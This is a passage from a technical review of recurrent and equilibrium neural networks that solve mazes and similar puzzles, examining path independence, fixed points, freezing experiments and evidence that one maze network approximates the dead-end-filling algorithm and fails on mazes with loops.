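A newer method adjusts the averaging at every iteration. Li, Muhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals*, studied a small recursive model that solves sudoku puzzles. It has recall but still overthinks, and its accuracy falls from 62.2% at 468 layers of effective depth to 58.1% at 1,872. Their replacement model moves its state only part of the way towards each proposed new state, by an amount that depends on the proposal's content.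 Among the puzzles that both models solved early, the original lost about a fifth of its solutions within 36 further updates, while the replacement lost none. The replacement keeps improving past 20,000 steps.

### Random starts and random endings

The progressive loss combines a random starting state, a random ending and a cut in the gradients. Bansal and colleagues tried to isolate the random start by always setting n to 0, and accuracy on 512-bit strings dropped from 97.12% to 90.27%. But this also moves the average ending from iteration 22.75 to 15.5, and the error margins of the two results, about two and six points, overlap. The experiment supports the full procedure but doesn't show which part of it helps.

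Zhou and colleagues separated the parts more cleanly in their looped transformers by comparing two training procedures with identical random endings, only one of which cut the gradients as the progressive loss does. With the cut, only one of three networks learned the task, and its accuracy fell to 27% by iteration 96. Without the cut, all three learned it and still got 97.9% of answers right at iteration 64. Here the random ending seems to protect the answer, and the cut seems to hurt. Three networks per procedure is a small sample, and Zhou and colleagues describe their version as an adaptation, so the result may not carry over to convolutional maze networks.

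Evidence from language models also indicates that the starting state matters. In *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025) studied models that update a state as they read text. They propose that these models fail on long texts because the state drifts into regions that training never covered. When they started training sequences from the final state of an unrelated sequence, 500 extra training steps were enough to extend models from about 2,000 tokens to 128,000. Starting from random noise hardly helped, and it failed on the larger models. The useful starting states were ones the model itself produces, which the progressive loss also uses.

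The model in *Exploration of Fast-Slow Latent Recurrence for Train-Short, Test-Long Generalization* (Takashiro, Koyama and colleagues, 2026) never resets its state between input symbols. After training on bracket strings of at most 40 symbols, it predicted about 80% of symbols correctly in strings of 100,000 symbols.

This account doesn't explain why the maze networks still work at iteration 500, because their training stops at iteration 30 and never includes such late states. They may work because the block reads only a small window at a time, and most windows in a half-solved large maze may look like windows in a half-solved small one, even though the whole state is new. If so, the block could fail on a maze of any size that contains unfamiliar local patterns.

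## Whether the repetitions settle on a fixed point

A network may still work at iteration 500 because its state has reached a fixed point by then, so a correct answer stays correct however long the network runs. According to Knutson and colleagues, Bansal and colleagues suspected that this is why their networks succeed. Other researchers have built networks whose output is a fixed point by definition.

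### Networks defined by an equation

Write u for the state, d for the problem, T for the recurrent block with recall and P for the head. A recurrent network computes u_j = T(u_{j−1}, d) for j = 1 to K and outputs P(u_K). An equilibrium network outputs P(u*), where u* is a state that satisfies

u* = T(u*, d)

The equation does not contain K. It specifies which state to use but not how to find it. For the one-number block s/2 + x with x = 3, ten iterations starting from 0 give 5.994, while solving s = s/2 + 3 gives exactly 6.

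The state of a maze network is far too large for algebra, so a program has to approximate u*. It can apply T until the state barely changes, or it can use a root-finder such as Broyden's method. Broyden's method uses the states tried so far to estimate how T(u, d) − u depends on u, then steps to where that estimate is zero. Repeating T and using a root-finder can give different results. For example, a root-finder can find the fixed point of the block 2s − 3, which is 3, but repeating the block from 3.1 gives 3.2, 3.4, 3.8 and so on, further away each time.

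Training can also use the fixed-point equation to compute gradients. If the block updates the state s to a·s + x, with a trainable weight a between 0 and 1, the fixed point is x/(1 − a). Its derivative with respect to a is x/(1 − a)², which doesn't depend on the states the solver passed through. In a whole network, the same calculation requires inverting a large matrix, so some training methods use an approximation that takes less computation.

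*Reasoning on the Simplex* (2026) traces the idea back to Almeida and Pineda's 1987 networks, which received a constant input at every step and ran until they reached a fixed point. Early graph networks made the update a contraction, so each problem had a single fixed point. The deep equilibrium models of 2019 dropped this restriction, and their architecture does not guarantee that a fixed point exists.

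### Path independence

Anil, Pokle and colleagues (2022), in *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation*, argue that the important property is whether the starting state affects the outcome. A computation is path independent if it reaches the same long-run behaviour, which can be a fixed point or a limit cycle, from any starting state. The rule (s + 1)/2 is path independent because repeating it approaches 1 from any starting value, but the rule s + 1 is not, because its value always depends on where it started and how long it has run.

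One hypothesis is that networks gain more from extra iterations if they fit the training data in a path-independent way, meaning that their end state doesn't depend on their starting state. An unfamiliar intermediate state then does no lasting harm, because the network can still reach the same end state from it. A path-independent network needs recall, which feeds the maze back in at every iteration, because otherwise its end state could not depend on the maze.

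Anil and colleagues measure the property by running a network on two problems from its usual starting state and saving both final states. They then run it again on each problem, starting from the other problem's final state. The asymptotic alignment score is the average cosine similarity between the first and second final states for the same problem. It is 1 if the two states point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Bansal and colleagues had made a similar swap between mazes, but they measured whether the network recovered the answer rather than comparing the states.

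A network could score well on swapped states and still be sensitive to other starting states. Anil and colleagues therefore used an optimizer on 13×13 mazes and 64-bit strings to look for the starting states that would change the final state most.

| Network | Score | Accuracy | Score, worst start found | Accuracy, worst start found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes, path dependent | 0.32 | 87% | 0.09 | 0% |
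| Mazes, path independent | 1.00 | 100% | 1.00 | 100% |
| Strings, path dependent | 0.62 | 67% | 0.18 | 0% |
| Strings, path independent | 0.99 | 100% | 0.99 | 100% |

The score predicts robustness well here, but the path-dependent maze network was trained with 8 iterations and the other with 32, so the difference in accuracy can't be attributed to path independence alone. The path-dependent network still solves 87% of mazes larger than those it trained on if it starts from its usual state.

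Anil and colleagues made a broader comparison on prefix sums, training 12 networks with each of several methods and varying the depth, the learning rate and a form of weight normalization. They tested the networks on strings of 16 to 256 bits with 512 solver iterations. Networks with higher scores were more accurate, and some with low scores got worse when run for longer. The researchers saw the same pattern on blurred digits, matrix inversion and copying the edge values of a graph.

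They then retrained one set of 12 networks in three ways:

- Half of each batch started from zero and half from random noise.
- The number of iterations varied at random, from 3 to 63 for half of the networks and from 32 to 64 for the rest.
- An extra loss term penalized similar final states when the same problem started from different noise.

The first two changes raised both the score and the accuracy, and the penalty lowered both. Some networks trained from mixed starts ran for only six iterations in training and did poorly after six iterations, even on strings of the training length. With more iterations, they solved all strings of that length and nearly all 64-bit strings.

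These experiments are better evidence than the correlation, and the one with mixed starts best isolates the effect of path independence. Training with a random number of iterations also rewards a network for keeping its answer, which helped by itself in the looped transformers of Zhou and colleagues. The penalty adds a second training goal that may compete with accuracy.

The hypothesis covers only networks that fit their training data, because a network that ends at zero on every problem is also perfectly path independent.

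Anil and colleagues also looked at individual strings. In some runs the solver approached a fixed point, in others it followed a small orbit, and in a few it diverged. Scores and accuracy were high for both fixed points and orbits and low for divergence, which suggests that a small orbit is no worse than a fixed point.

### Two alternating states

Knutson and colleagues measured where the states end up in two published maze networks. The first, DT-Net, comes from Bansal and colleagues; it uses recall and was trained with the progressive loss. The second, PI-Net, is an equilibrium network from Anil and colleagues, trained with both mixed starts and random depths. Each network has about 780,000 weights.

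Knutson and colleagues ran the test on 100 loop-free mazes of each size, all with a single open neighbour at the start, and recorded the states from iteration 3,001 to 3,400. They summarized each set of states with two Betti numbers, B₀ and B₁. With a small ball centred on every state, B₀ is the number of separate clumps the balls form, and B₁ is the number of loops that enclose a hole.

A fixed point gives B₀ = 1 and B₁ = 0. Alternating between two states gives B₀ = 2 and B₁ = 0, and jumping between two loops gives B₀ = 2 and B₁ = 2. The table shows how many mazes had each outcome for DT-Net.

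| Outcome | 9×9 | 19×19 | 29×29 | 39×39 | 49×49 | 59×59 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed point | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One clump, one loop | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two alternating states | 79 | 88 | 95 | 100 | 98 | 98 |
| Two clumps, one loop | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two loops | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

PI-Net settled on a fixed point for every maze at every size, but DT-Net was more accurate. With 3,000 iterations, DT-Net solved every test maze of this kind, up to 99×99, while PI-Net failed on some 69×69 mazes.

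Knutson and colleagues report no correlation between the kind of long-run behaviour and accuracy. DT-Net had no failures, so no correlation could have appeared within it. The results show that a network can alternate between states and still be perfectly accurate, and that a fixed point can encode a wrong route.

The dynamics of DT-Net and PI-Net are also harder to compare directly because DT-Net produces its states by repeating its block, while PI-Net uses Broyden's method, which is designed to find fixed points. When Anil and colleagues ran another of their maze networks by plain repetition, it often ended in a limit cycle and still gave the right answer. The steps within those cycles were small, between 0.5% and 1.5% of the length of the state vector.

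PI-Net also depends heavily on a solver setting that limits how many earlier states Broyden's method can use for its estimate. With the limit at 40, apparently the original value, PI-Net failed on every 49×49 maze, so Knutson and colleagues raised it to 1,000. The fixed points therefore depend on both the network and its solver.

The answer can stay constant while the state alternates, because the head discards most of the state. It reduces 128 numbers per pixel to two, so many different states produce the same route. Suppose the state is a pair (a, b), and each iteration replaces a with a/2 + x and b with −b. With x = 3 and b starting at 1, the state ends up alternating between (6, 1) and (6, −1). If the head outputs only a, the answer settles at 6. The training loss depends only on the output, so it doesn't penalize the alternation in b.

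This matters because a common stopping rule ends the run when the distance between successive states, ‖u_{j+1} − u_j‖, falls below a tolerance. In the example, that distance approaches 2, so a rule with a small tolerance never ends the run. The same happens when DT-Net alternates. A program using this rule would run to its iteration limit even if the correct route had been present for thousands of iterations.

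Comparing each state with the one two iterations earlier would detect two alternating states, but not movement around two loops. If a state repeats exactly, the states that followed it will repeat too, because the network applies the same block each time. A program could watch the output instead, but it might stop too early, because the output can stay the same for several iterations and then change again.

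### Freezing one pixel at a time

Zhou and colleagues' freezing experiment also shows how long a pixel's state has to keep changing after its label is right. The experiment used a network released by Bansal and colleagues. Without freezing, it solved all 32 of the 9×9 mazes at every iteration from 25 to 120. Zhou and colleagues define the arrival of a pixel's answer as the last iteration at which its label changes in an undisturbed run, which is iteration 6.2 on average for 9×9 mazes. When a pixel's answer arrived, they saved its state and wrote it back after every later iteration, while unfrozen pixels continued to update. The table gives the number of mazes solved at iteration 120.

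| Treatment | 9×9 | 33×33 |
|---|---|---|
| No freezing | 32 | 19 |
| Frozen on arrival | 0 | 0 |
| Frozen one iteration later | 3 | 0 |
| Frozen two iterations later | 28 | 2 |
| Frozen four iterations later | 32 | 18 |

A control run stored each pixel's label on arrival without freezing the pixel's state. The stored labels solved all 32 small mazes, so the answers were already correct when freezing would have begun.

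A pixel's state may therefore still need to change after its own label is right, because its neighbours' updates depend on those changes. In the simple flood, by contrast, a cell could be frozen without harm as soon as it becomes wet, because its neighbours' updates don't depend on any further change in it.

The looped transformers in the same study show this effect in isolation. Each position in a sequence gets its answer one iteration after the previous position. When Zhou and colleagues froze each position as soon as it got its answer, positions 1 and 2 stayed correct. When position 3 computed its answer, the only difference from a normal run was that position 1 had missed one update. In the models trained only on the final answer, that missed update lowered accuracy at position 3 to 68%.

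The experiments don't show what the missing updates contribute. In the maze network, a label changes as soon as one score overtakes the other, but the numbers behind it may need a few more iterations before they are strong enough to affect the neighbours. The head also reads a small window around each pixel, so a frozen pixel's label can still change when its neighbours do. This happened to 2.9% of the pixels frozen on arrival in the small mazes.

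The maze result comes from one trained network and 32 mazes per size, so it could be specific to that network. The larger mazes are harder to interpret because the undisturbed network was still solving more of them at iteration 120. The experiment also doesn't test path independence, since the starting state was always the same. Still, the success of the four-iteration delay shows that the 9×9 solutions don't need a pixel's state to keep changing after that delay, so any later alternation seems to be a by-product.

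### Staying with the right answer

The strongest evidence that settling matters comes from sudoku. *Think Shallow, Solve Deep* describes a recurrent network trained with a loss term that penalizes changes in the network's state during the last training iteration. On puzzles with more blanks than any in training, the network solved 34%. Without the term, its state drifted and it solved 3%. But a version that could not exchange information along rows, columns and boxes settled most strongly and solved none. The paper concludes that settling is necessary but not sufficient.

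For mazes, DT-Net is a counterexample to the first half of that conclusion, at least if settling means that the whole state stops changing. A proof in the same paper helps explain why. It shows that the answer can never change if all the remaining movement adds up to less than the margin, which is the distance from the current state to the nearest state with a different answer. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. DT-Net's movement adds up without limit, but its answer stays the same because the network never reaches a state that the head decodes differently.

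Not all networks settle. In *Invariant-Measure Reasoners*, Inui, Konishi and Kawahara (2026) show a transformer-based maze network whose state goes round a loop while its answer switches between right and wrong. They address this by averaging the output head's scores over many iterations. If the correct label scores 3 points higher than the wrong one in one half of the cycle and 1 point lower in the other, it scores 1 point higher on average. Averaging made answers more stable and improved accuracy in many of their maze and sudoku tests. In some settings, networks trained this way settled less often than the originals but were still highly accurate. Averaging can also stabilize a wrong answer if the wrong label has the higher average score.

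Language models with repeated blocks seem to be more reliable when they settle. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) finds that models which reach a fixed point keep working in the same way beyond their training depth, while others drift. For some tasks, a fixed point would be a mistake. *LSTM-UT and Bounded Gated Memory for Looped Transformers* (2026) gives the example of a network that has to keep advancing a cellular automaton. *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* (2026) attributes the behaviour a network acquires to the pressures of training rather than to repetition alone.

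Convergence to a fixed point therefore accompanies success in some networks but doesn't explain it. To succeed, a network has to bring its state into the region that the head decodes as the correct answer, and keep it there. It can do so by settling on a fixed point in that region or by alternating between states within it, as DT-Net does. Path independence comes closer to explaining success because it accounts for recovery from unfamiliar states. However, whether the result reached from different starting states is correct depends on the rule the block applies to each neighbourhood.

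## Dead-end filling, the rule recovered from a maze network

The best-supported candidate for DT-Net's local rule is dead-end filling, which closes cells that cannot lie on the route until only the route remains open.

### Closing dead ends round by round

Every cell that isn't a wall starts open. In each round, all the open cells update at once, and a cell closes if it has at most one open neighbour. The start and the goal never close. Closed cells stay closed, and the procedure ends after a round in which no cell closes.

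The rule works because a walker who passes through a cell has to enter from one neighbour and leave by another. A cell with only one open neighbour is therefore useless unless the walk begins or ends there.

For the loop-free example graph, the table lists the open neighbours of each node, apart from S and G, before each round.

| Node | Before round 1 | Before round 2 | Before round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
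| A | S, B, C | S, B, C | S, B |
| B | A, G, E | A, G | A, G |
| C | A, D | A | closed |
| D | C | closed | closed |
| E | B | closed | closed |

D and E close in round 1 because each has only one neighbour. C then has only A as an open neighbour, so it closes in round 2. A and B still have two open neighbours each, so round 3 closes nothing and the path S–A–B–G remains.

On a grid, a single convolutional layer can carry out one round, as it can for the flood. Let N be the number of open cells among a cell's four neighbours. Let o be 1 if the cell itself is open and 0 otherwise, and let e be 1 if it is the start or the goal and 0 otherwise. The cell's new state is 1 if N + 5o + 2e is greater than 6, and 0 otherwise. A closed cell's total is at most 4, so it stays closed. An ordinary open cell's total is N + 5, so it stays open only if at least two of its neighbours are open. The start and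 goal have totals of at least 7, so they always stay open.

### Why it solves every loop-free maze

The proof has to show that the route never closes and that everything else does.

Suppose part of the route did close, and consider the first round in which this happened. The whole route was open until then, so every cell on it except the start and the goal had at least two open neighbours (the cells before and after it on the route) and could not have closed in that round. This half of the proof doesn't depend on the maze being loop-free, so in any maze, dead-end filling preserves every route that visits no cell twice.

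Removing the route from a loop-free maze leaves a set of side branches. Each branch connects to the route at exactly one place, because a second connection would create a loop. In any branch that still has open cells, the open cell farthest from the route has one neighbour nearer to the route, and any neighbours farther away have already closed, so it closes in the next round. Each round therefore closes at least one side cell until none are open.

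The number of rounds depends on the heights of the side cells. A side cell has height 1 if no cell lies behind it, as seen from the route. Otherwise, its height is one more than the greatest height among the cells directly behind it. D and E have height 1, and C has height 2. A cell of height h closes in round h, because until then it has an open neighbour towards the route and at least one behind it. The procedure therefore needs as many rounds as the deepest side branch has cells from its mouth to its farthest tip.

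The number of rounds dead-end filling takes does not depend on the length of the route. A route of 1,000 cells whose side branches are at most three cells deep takes three rounds, while a flood from the start needs 999 rounds just to reach the goal. With a short route and one very deep side branch, the flood reaches the goal before dead-end filling finishes. Dead-end filling can finish before information could travel from the start to the goal because it does not check whether a route exists. If the start and goal were in separate loop-free pieces, it would leave those two cells open and close everything else.

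### What stays open in a maze with loops

Adding the edge D–E to the example gives D the neighbours C and E, and E the neighbours B and D. Every node other than S and G now has at least two open neighbours, so round 1 closes nothing. The output is the whole graph, with both the three-step and six-step routes still open.

In general, dead-end filling leaves the largest set of open cells that includes the start and the goal and gives every other cell at least two neighbours in the set. The remaining cells must have this property, because otherwise another round would close at least one of them. Any other set with the property also survives in full, because the first of its cells to close would still have at least two open neighbours and so would not be a dead end. The order of closing therefore doesn't matter, and dead ends can be closed one at a time or all at once.

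The result is easier to picture if an extra passage joins the start directly to the goal. The start and goal then no longer need to be exempted from filling, and the procedure leaves the graph's 2-core, the largest part in which every node has at least two neighbours. In a loop-free maze, the extra passage creates exactly one loop, made up of the route and the passage.

Every loop in the maze survives, however far it is from the route, because each cell on a loop has two neighbours on that loop. The corridor that connects the loop to the route also survives. If a new node F had edges to C and D in the original tree, then C, D and F would form a loop behind A. All three would stay open, even though a walker from S to G would have to pass through A twice to visit them. A single loop anywhere therefore makes the output wrong if the task is to mark only one shortest route.

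### Reading the rule from pictures

Looking at a trained network's intermediate outputs gives the weakest evidence that it fills dead ends. Ivanitskiy, Spies, Valentine and colleagues (2023), in *understanding mesa optimization using toy models*, write that a recurrent convolutional network trained on maze images seems to solve loop-free mazes this way. They describe the plain rule, which removes a node with one remaining neighbour unless it is the start or the goal. But they mention it only as background to a project on transformers and present no data for it.

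In an informal experiment from February 2023, a researcher trained the network of Bansal and colleagues on 9×9 mazes, ran it on one 33×33 maze and plotted the output at each of 40 iterations. The plots suggested a version of the rule in which two kinds of paint spread along the corridors, negative from dead ends and positive from the start and goal. Paint stops at a junction until all but one of the adjoining paths have filled. The junction then turns positive if any of the filled paths is positive, and negative otherwise.

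In the loop-free example, D and E start negative, and S and G start positive. C turns negative because of D. B turns positive because E and G both have paint and one of them is positive. A then has paint on every side, some of it positive, so it turns positive too. The result is the same as for plain dead-end filling, but the plain rule never changes the cells on the route, whereas the paint has to reach every one of them. A long route therefore takes more time even if it has no side branches.

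Taken literally, the paint version also makes mistakes that the plain rule avoids. Suppose the example continues past the goal, G, with edges G–H and H–I. Node I is a dead end and starts negative, while G starts positive. Node H, between them, turns positive even though the route ends at G. Plain dead-end filling closes I and then H. In their standard test mazes, Knutson and colleagues required only the start to be at a dead end, so the goal could lie partway along a corridor. DT-Net still solved every one of these mazes. If it does spread positive paint, it must somehow stop the paint from spreading past the goal.

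*NeuralSolver* describes what looks like a similar process in a different recurrent network, trained to predict only a player's next step in a maze. It plots where the network's state had stopped changing during a run on a 61×61 maze. The state appears to settle at the dead ends first and then along the paths towards the player, which *NeuralSolver* interprets as a parallel algorithm that starts from the dead ends. The network can predict the right step before the whole route has emerged. These plots suggest that dead-end filling isn't limited to one architecture, but a settled state could mean either that a cell is closed or that it is on the route.

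Pictures of this kind can rule out some rules, but they are much less useful for identifying the exact one. A network that flooded the maze and then traced the route back from the goal wouldn't need to darken side branches from their tips inwards. But many other rules would produce that order, because information takes time to travel. If it travels one cell per round, the tip of a side branch twenty cells deep can be identified as a dead end in round 1, but the cell at the mouth can't receive information about whether the branch ends or continues to the goal before round 20. No local rule can safely close a cell sooner than dead-end filling does, unless information about a complete route elsewhere reaches that cell first. Any network that labels each side cell as soon as it safely can will therefore produce much the same frames.

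### Matching wrong answers

Knutson and colleagues found stronger evidence in DT-Net's mistakes. On mazes with loops, its outputs contained whole loops, as the outputs of dead-end filling do. The researchers implemented the algorithm themselves and ran both it and DT-Net on 143,000 mazes of various sizes and percolation values. The two outputs were identical on all but about 1,700 of the mazes (98.8%), including mazes where both were wrong.

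The loop-free mazes in this test are weak evidence because each has one correct answer, which any good solver would find. The mazes with loops are more informative because dead-end filling gets all of them wrong. Even a low percolation produces many mazes with loops. A 9×9 maze has 40 places where a passage could join neighbouring nodes, and the original tree uses 24 of them, leaving 16 walls that percolation can open. If each opens with probability 0.1, only about 19% of the mazes stay free of loops. A 19×19 maze has 81 such walls, so only about 0.02% stay free of loops.

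Very high percolation is also less informative, because when nearly every wall is open, the maze has hardly any dead ends and dead-end filling returns it almost unchanged. A network that simply marked every open cell would produce nearly the same output. The best test is a maze with a few loops and many side branches, because a network has to remove the branches and keep the loops to match dead-end filling's wrong answer. Knutson and colleagues break the results down by size and percolation, and they describe DT-Net's agreement as near perfect.

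PI-Net agreed with dead-end filling far less often. Its outputs usually looked similar, but they were missing segments on large mazes and mazes with many loops. An exact-match score counts one missing segment as complete disagreement, so it understates the resemblance. But the gaps are a real difference, because dead-end filling never breaks a route. Knutson and colleagues conclude that PI-Net has also learned to approximate the algorithm, but less successfully.

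The DT-Net result applies only to mazes whose start has one open neighbour. The network makes many errors on other mazes that dead-end filling would solve. The result also comes from a single trained network. Knutson and colleagues trained many others and found no clear-cut evidence that any of them had learned an algorithm. Networks trained on some mazes with loops had higher overall accuracy, but their outputs were less consistent and harder to match to a known method. Knutson's thesis, *Generalizing with neural networks on mazes* (2025), states without qualification that a model trained on loop-free mazes emulates dead-end filling. The paper's more cautious wording, that one network has "approximately learned" a form of it, fits the evidence better.

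### Why training could favour this rule

The training mazes contain no loops, so a rule that finds shortest routes and a rule that only removes dead ends both solve every one of them. The ability to compare two routes by length therefore does not lower the training loss.

Dead-end filling is also the simpler of the two. It needs one bit per cell and a count of neighbours, whereas a flood that records distances has to store numbers that grow with the maze, so a larger maze would produce distances that never occurred in training. Dead-end filling avoids this problem because each step involves the same few arrangements of open and closed cells in a maze of any size. Knutson and colleagues ask whether these networks may learn the simplest algorithm that fits the training data.

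Speed may also contribute, because the progressive loss rewards correct answers at early iterations and dead-end filling finishes as soon as it has closed the deepest side branch. The output can be correct even if no signal has crossed from one end of the route to the other.

However, the evidence that this reward shaped the rule is weak. The progressive loss had very little weight in the maze experiments. It could still matter late in training, when the ordinary loss is close to zero. But Bansal and colleagues' networks with recall alone were almost as fast on 13×13 mazes. Knutson and colleagues ran the agreement test only on the best published network from each of the two earlier papers, so their results don't show which rule the networks trained without the progressive loss learned. Running the same test on those networks would help separate the effect of the loss from the effect of the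 data.

### Same outputs, different steps

Knutson and colleagues say that DT-Net emulates dead-end filling, meaning only that its outputs match the algorithm's. The order of closing dead ends doesn't affect the result, so a network could clear one branch at a time, or close a whole short corridor in a single iteration, and still pass the agreement test perfectly.

DT-Net would agree more strongly with dead-end filling if its intermediate states also matched the algorithm's. Knutson and colleagues say that *Algorithm Design for Learned Algorithms* (2023), by Schwarzschild, McLeish and others, provides some evidence of this, but they do not describe the comparison or give figures from it.

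Even if a network's steps match the rule's, it may not have learned the rule in general. *When Intermediate Supervision Doesn’t Help* describes recurrent convolutional networks trained to reproduce the steps of systematic search strategies on mazes. The networks reproduced the steps at test time but generalized worse than networks trained only on the answers, and their performance collapsed on mazes with different topologies. A comparison of steps therefore has to include mazes unlike those in training, just as the comparison of outputs did.

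Two experiments on networks of DT-Net's design give some evidence about the steps, and neither fits the plain rule. In one, Bansal and colleagues replaced a network's state with one from a different maze, and the network still found the right route. Under the plain rule, closed cells stay closed, so the network could never recover from a state in which part of the route is closed. Letting cells reopen when they have two open neighbours doesn't fully fix this. If A and B are both closed on the route S–A–B–G, each has only one open neighbour, so neither ever reopens.

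In the other experiment, Zhou and colleagues froze each pixel's state when its label became final, and the network solved none of the mazes. Freezing would do no harm under the plain rule, because each cell's update depends only on whether its neighbours are open or closed.

A version of dead-end filling in which each cell sends a separate signal to each neighbour would recover from a wrong state. The signal is 1 if the sending cell is the start or the goal, or if it has just received a 1 from any of its other neighbours. Otherwise, the signal is 0. In a loop-free maze, the signal from C to A should end up as 0, because neither the start nor the goal lies behind C. The signal from B to A should end up as 1, because the goal lies behind B. A cell is on the route if it is the start or the goal, or if it receives a 1 from at least two neighbours.

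The signals out of dead ends are correct after one round, whatever they were before, and the correct values then spread inwards until they replace every wrong one. If all the signals start at 1, the 0s move up the side branches from the tips, in the same order as plain dead-end filling. If they start from another maze's solution, some 1s must also be restored, which can take longer, as it did for Bansal and colleagues' networks. Tracking direction also solves the problem of the goal partway along a corridor, since H receives a 1 from G but a 0 from I.

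DT-Net's state has 128 channels per pixel, enough to hold four such signals, so this version is possible. The recovery experiment is only indirect evidence for it, however. This version also cannot be the whole explanation, because it would solve loop-free mazes whose start has several open neighbours, and DT-Net often fails on these.

Changing individual cells in the middle of a run could settle the matter. Researchers would first have to find how the state represents a closed cell, then copy that pattern onto one cell of the route and hold it there. If the network fills dead ends, the cells on either side should close one after another until only the start and goal remain. In the example, holding B closed leaves A with S as its only open neighbour, so A closes too. After B is released, the plain rule would leave the route closed, while the version with directions would restore it.

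Researchers could also hold D, the tip of a side branch, open. C would then keep two open neighbours, so dead-end filling should leave the whole branch in the output. A network that traced a shortest route back from the goal would leave C out, because D's mark has no effect on C's distance from the start. As a control, they could copy the state of one ordinary route cell onto another, which should change nothing.

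The weights allow a more direct test. One iteration reaches only five pixels in each direction, so researchers could vary the number of open neighbours around a cell and record its state over the next few iterations. If the network fills dead ends, the outcome should change when the number of open neighbours goes from one to two, whatever the cell's distance from the start and the goal. No published work appears to have run these tests on DT-Net.

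## Mazes on which the learned rule fails

DT-Net's perfect scores on large mazes come from tests that changed only the size of the maze. Like the training mazes, the test mazes had no loops and started at a dead end. Knutson and colleagues also varied these two conditions, and both changes caused failures that extra iterations did not fix. They counted an answer as correct only if it was a shortest valid route.

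### Starts with several open neighbours

To vary the start, Knutson and colleagues let the maze generator pick any node except the goal and its direct neighbours. The mazes still had no loops. On 9×9 mazes, DT-Net's accuracy fell from 1.00 to 0.72 and PI-Net's from 1.00 to 0.94. Some of the random starts were still dead ends, which both networks had handled perfectly, so their failure rates on the other starts must be higher than 28% and 6%. Accuracy was lower when the start had more open neighbours.

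Dead-end filling solves these mazes too. If the walk in the loop-free example graph starts at A instead of S, then S is an ordinary dead end and closes in round 1 along with D and E. C closes in round 2, and the route A–B–G remains. A network that ran the rule exactly would solve every maze. DT-Net's errors here are the clearest evidence that it only approximates dead-end filling, even though it matched the rule's output on 98.8% of mazes with dead-end starts.

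The share of failures stayed roughly constant as the mazes grew, which suggests that the problem lies around the start, since a maze of any size has exactly one. If DT-Net were bad at removing side branches, it should do worse on larger mazes, which have more of them. In the training mazes, the start always had one open neighbour, so the route always left through it. The block could therefore have learned to mark any open cell next to the start, which is correct on every training maze but can be wrong when the start has two open neighbours.

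This would fit Knutson and colleagues' remark in the appendix that mistakes are often in the start cell or right beside it. But it can't be the whole explanation, because some outputs are missing large parts of the route, and both networks solve some mazes whose start has several neighbours. Knutson and colleagues found no clear pattern in the failures.

### Loops that stay in the answer

DT-Net's accuracy drops rapidly as soon as percolation rises above zero, which allows loops in the maze, and PI-Net's drops almost identically. Running DT-Net beyond 30 iterations did not change its outputs. Extra iterations help on a large loop-free maze because the rule is right but hasn't finished, whereas on a maze with loops the rule has already finished without removing them.

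A network that follows dead-end filling can solve only mazes without loops. A 29×29 maze has 196 walls that percolation can open, and even at a percolation of 0.01 only about 14% of such mazes have no loop. The collapse is therefore expected from a network that fills dead ends, unlike the failures at the start. Larger mazes have more walls that can open, so testing on them at a fixed percolation also means testing on mazes with more loops.

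### Retraining on mazes with loops

Neither network had seen a loop in training, so Knutson and colleagues trained new networks on 9×9 mazes with percolation values of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.99. They used three designs:

- DT-Net, with 0.78 million weights.
- IT-Net, an equilibrium network with 1.37 million weights. It replaced PI-Net, whose code was hard to adapt for training.
- FF-Net, a feed-forward baseline with 30 layers and 8.89 million weights, which cannot run for longer on a harder maze.

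Raising the percolation of the training mazes from 0 to 0.01 sharply increased overall accuracy, especially for DT-Net, even though only about 15% of the 9×9 training mazes then had at least one loop. Some increase was to be expected, because most of the test mazes had loops and the training mazes now resembled them more closely.

But the networks also became worse at extrapolating to larger mazes. DT-Net solved larger loop-free mazes perfectly when it was trained without loops, but did worse on them as the training percolation rose. The same happened to IT-Net. Knutson and colleagues could not identify an algorithm in any of the retrained networks. The only pattern was that accuracy fell as the test mazes became less like the training mazes.

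Knutson and colleagues suggest that the jump in accuracy may mean DT-Net had begun to emulate a different class of algorithms. In the thesis abstract, Knutson states more definitely that the jump indicates a switch. The jump alone is weak evidence for this, because a network could gain as much accuracy by learning how loops usually resolve in small mazes, which would help little in large ones. The matching test that worked for dead-end filling is also less useful here, because a correct shortest-route algorithm makes no mistakes for the network to reproduce.

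Equally short routes may have made training harder. A maze with loops can have several, but the target shows only one. In one example, IT-Net marked a route of length 9, while the target showed a different route of the same length. Knutson and colleagues' accuracy measure counts either route as correct, but a loss that compares pixels with the target penalizes any route other than the target's. If the network cannot predict which of two tied routes the target will show, it minimizes its expected loss by giving each a probability of one half, so its output does not show a clear route.

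The baseline helps separate the effect of the data from the effect of repeating a block. Knutson and colleagues describe the jump for all three designs together, which suggests that it doesn't depend on repetition. They also found that DT-Net and IT-Net generalized about equally well, and concluded that the diversity of the training data matters more than the choice of network. However, among the networks trained only on loop-free mazes, IT-Net did best on mazes with loops. Dead-end filling would have solved none of those mazes, so loop-free training data evidently doesn't force a network to learn that rule.

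### A wrong goal or a rule for trees

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a system keeps its abilities under new conditions but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. Knutson and colleagues suggest that it may explain the failures on loops, and they state more strongly in their abstract that logical extrapolation "is not immune" to the problem.

The description fits in some ways. The training mazes had no loops, so marking the shortest route and removing dead ends gave the same result, and training could not favour either goal. On mazes with loops, DT-Net competently clears the side branches but leaves the loops, as if its goal were to remove dead ends.

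A plainer explanation is that DT-Net has no goal that could be wrong and learned a rule that is correct only on trees. Similarly, the rule that every fourth year is a leap year works from 1904 to 2096 but fails in 2100, and we would not attribute that failure to a wrong goal.

The existing results favour the plainer explanation, that DT-Net has learned to fill dead ends. If its goal were to mark every possible route, it would leave out any loop joined to the route by a single corridor, because no route passes through such a loop. Dead-end filling keeps these loops, and DT-Net's outputs almost always match those of dead-end filling. The goal of leaving no dead ends would fit the outputs, but it only restates the rule.

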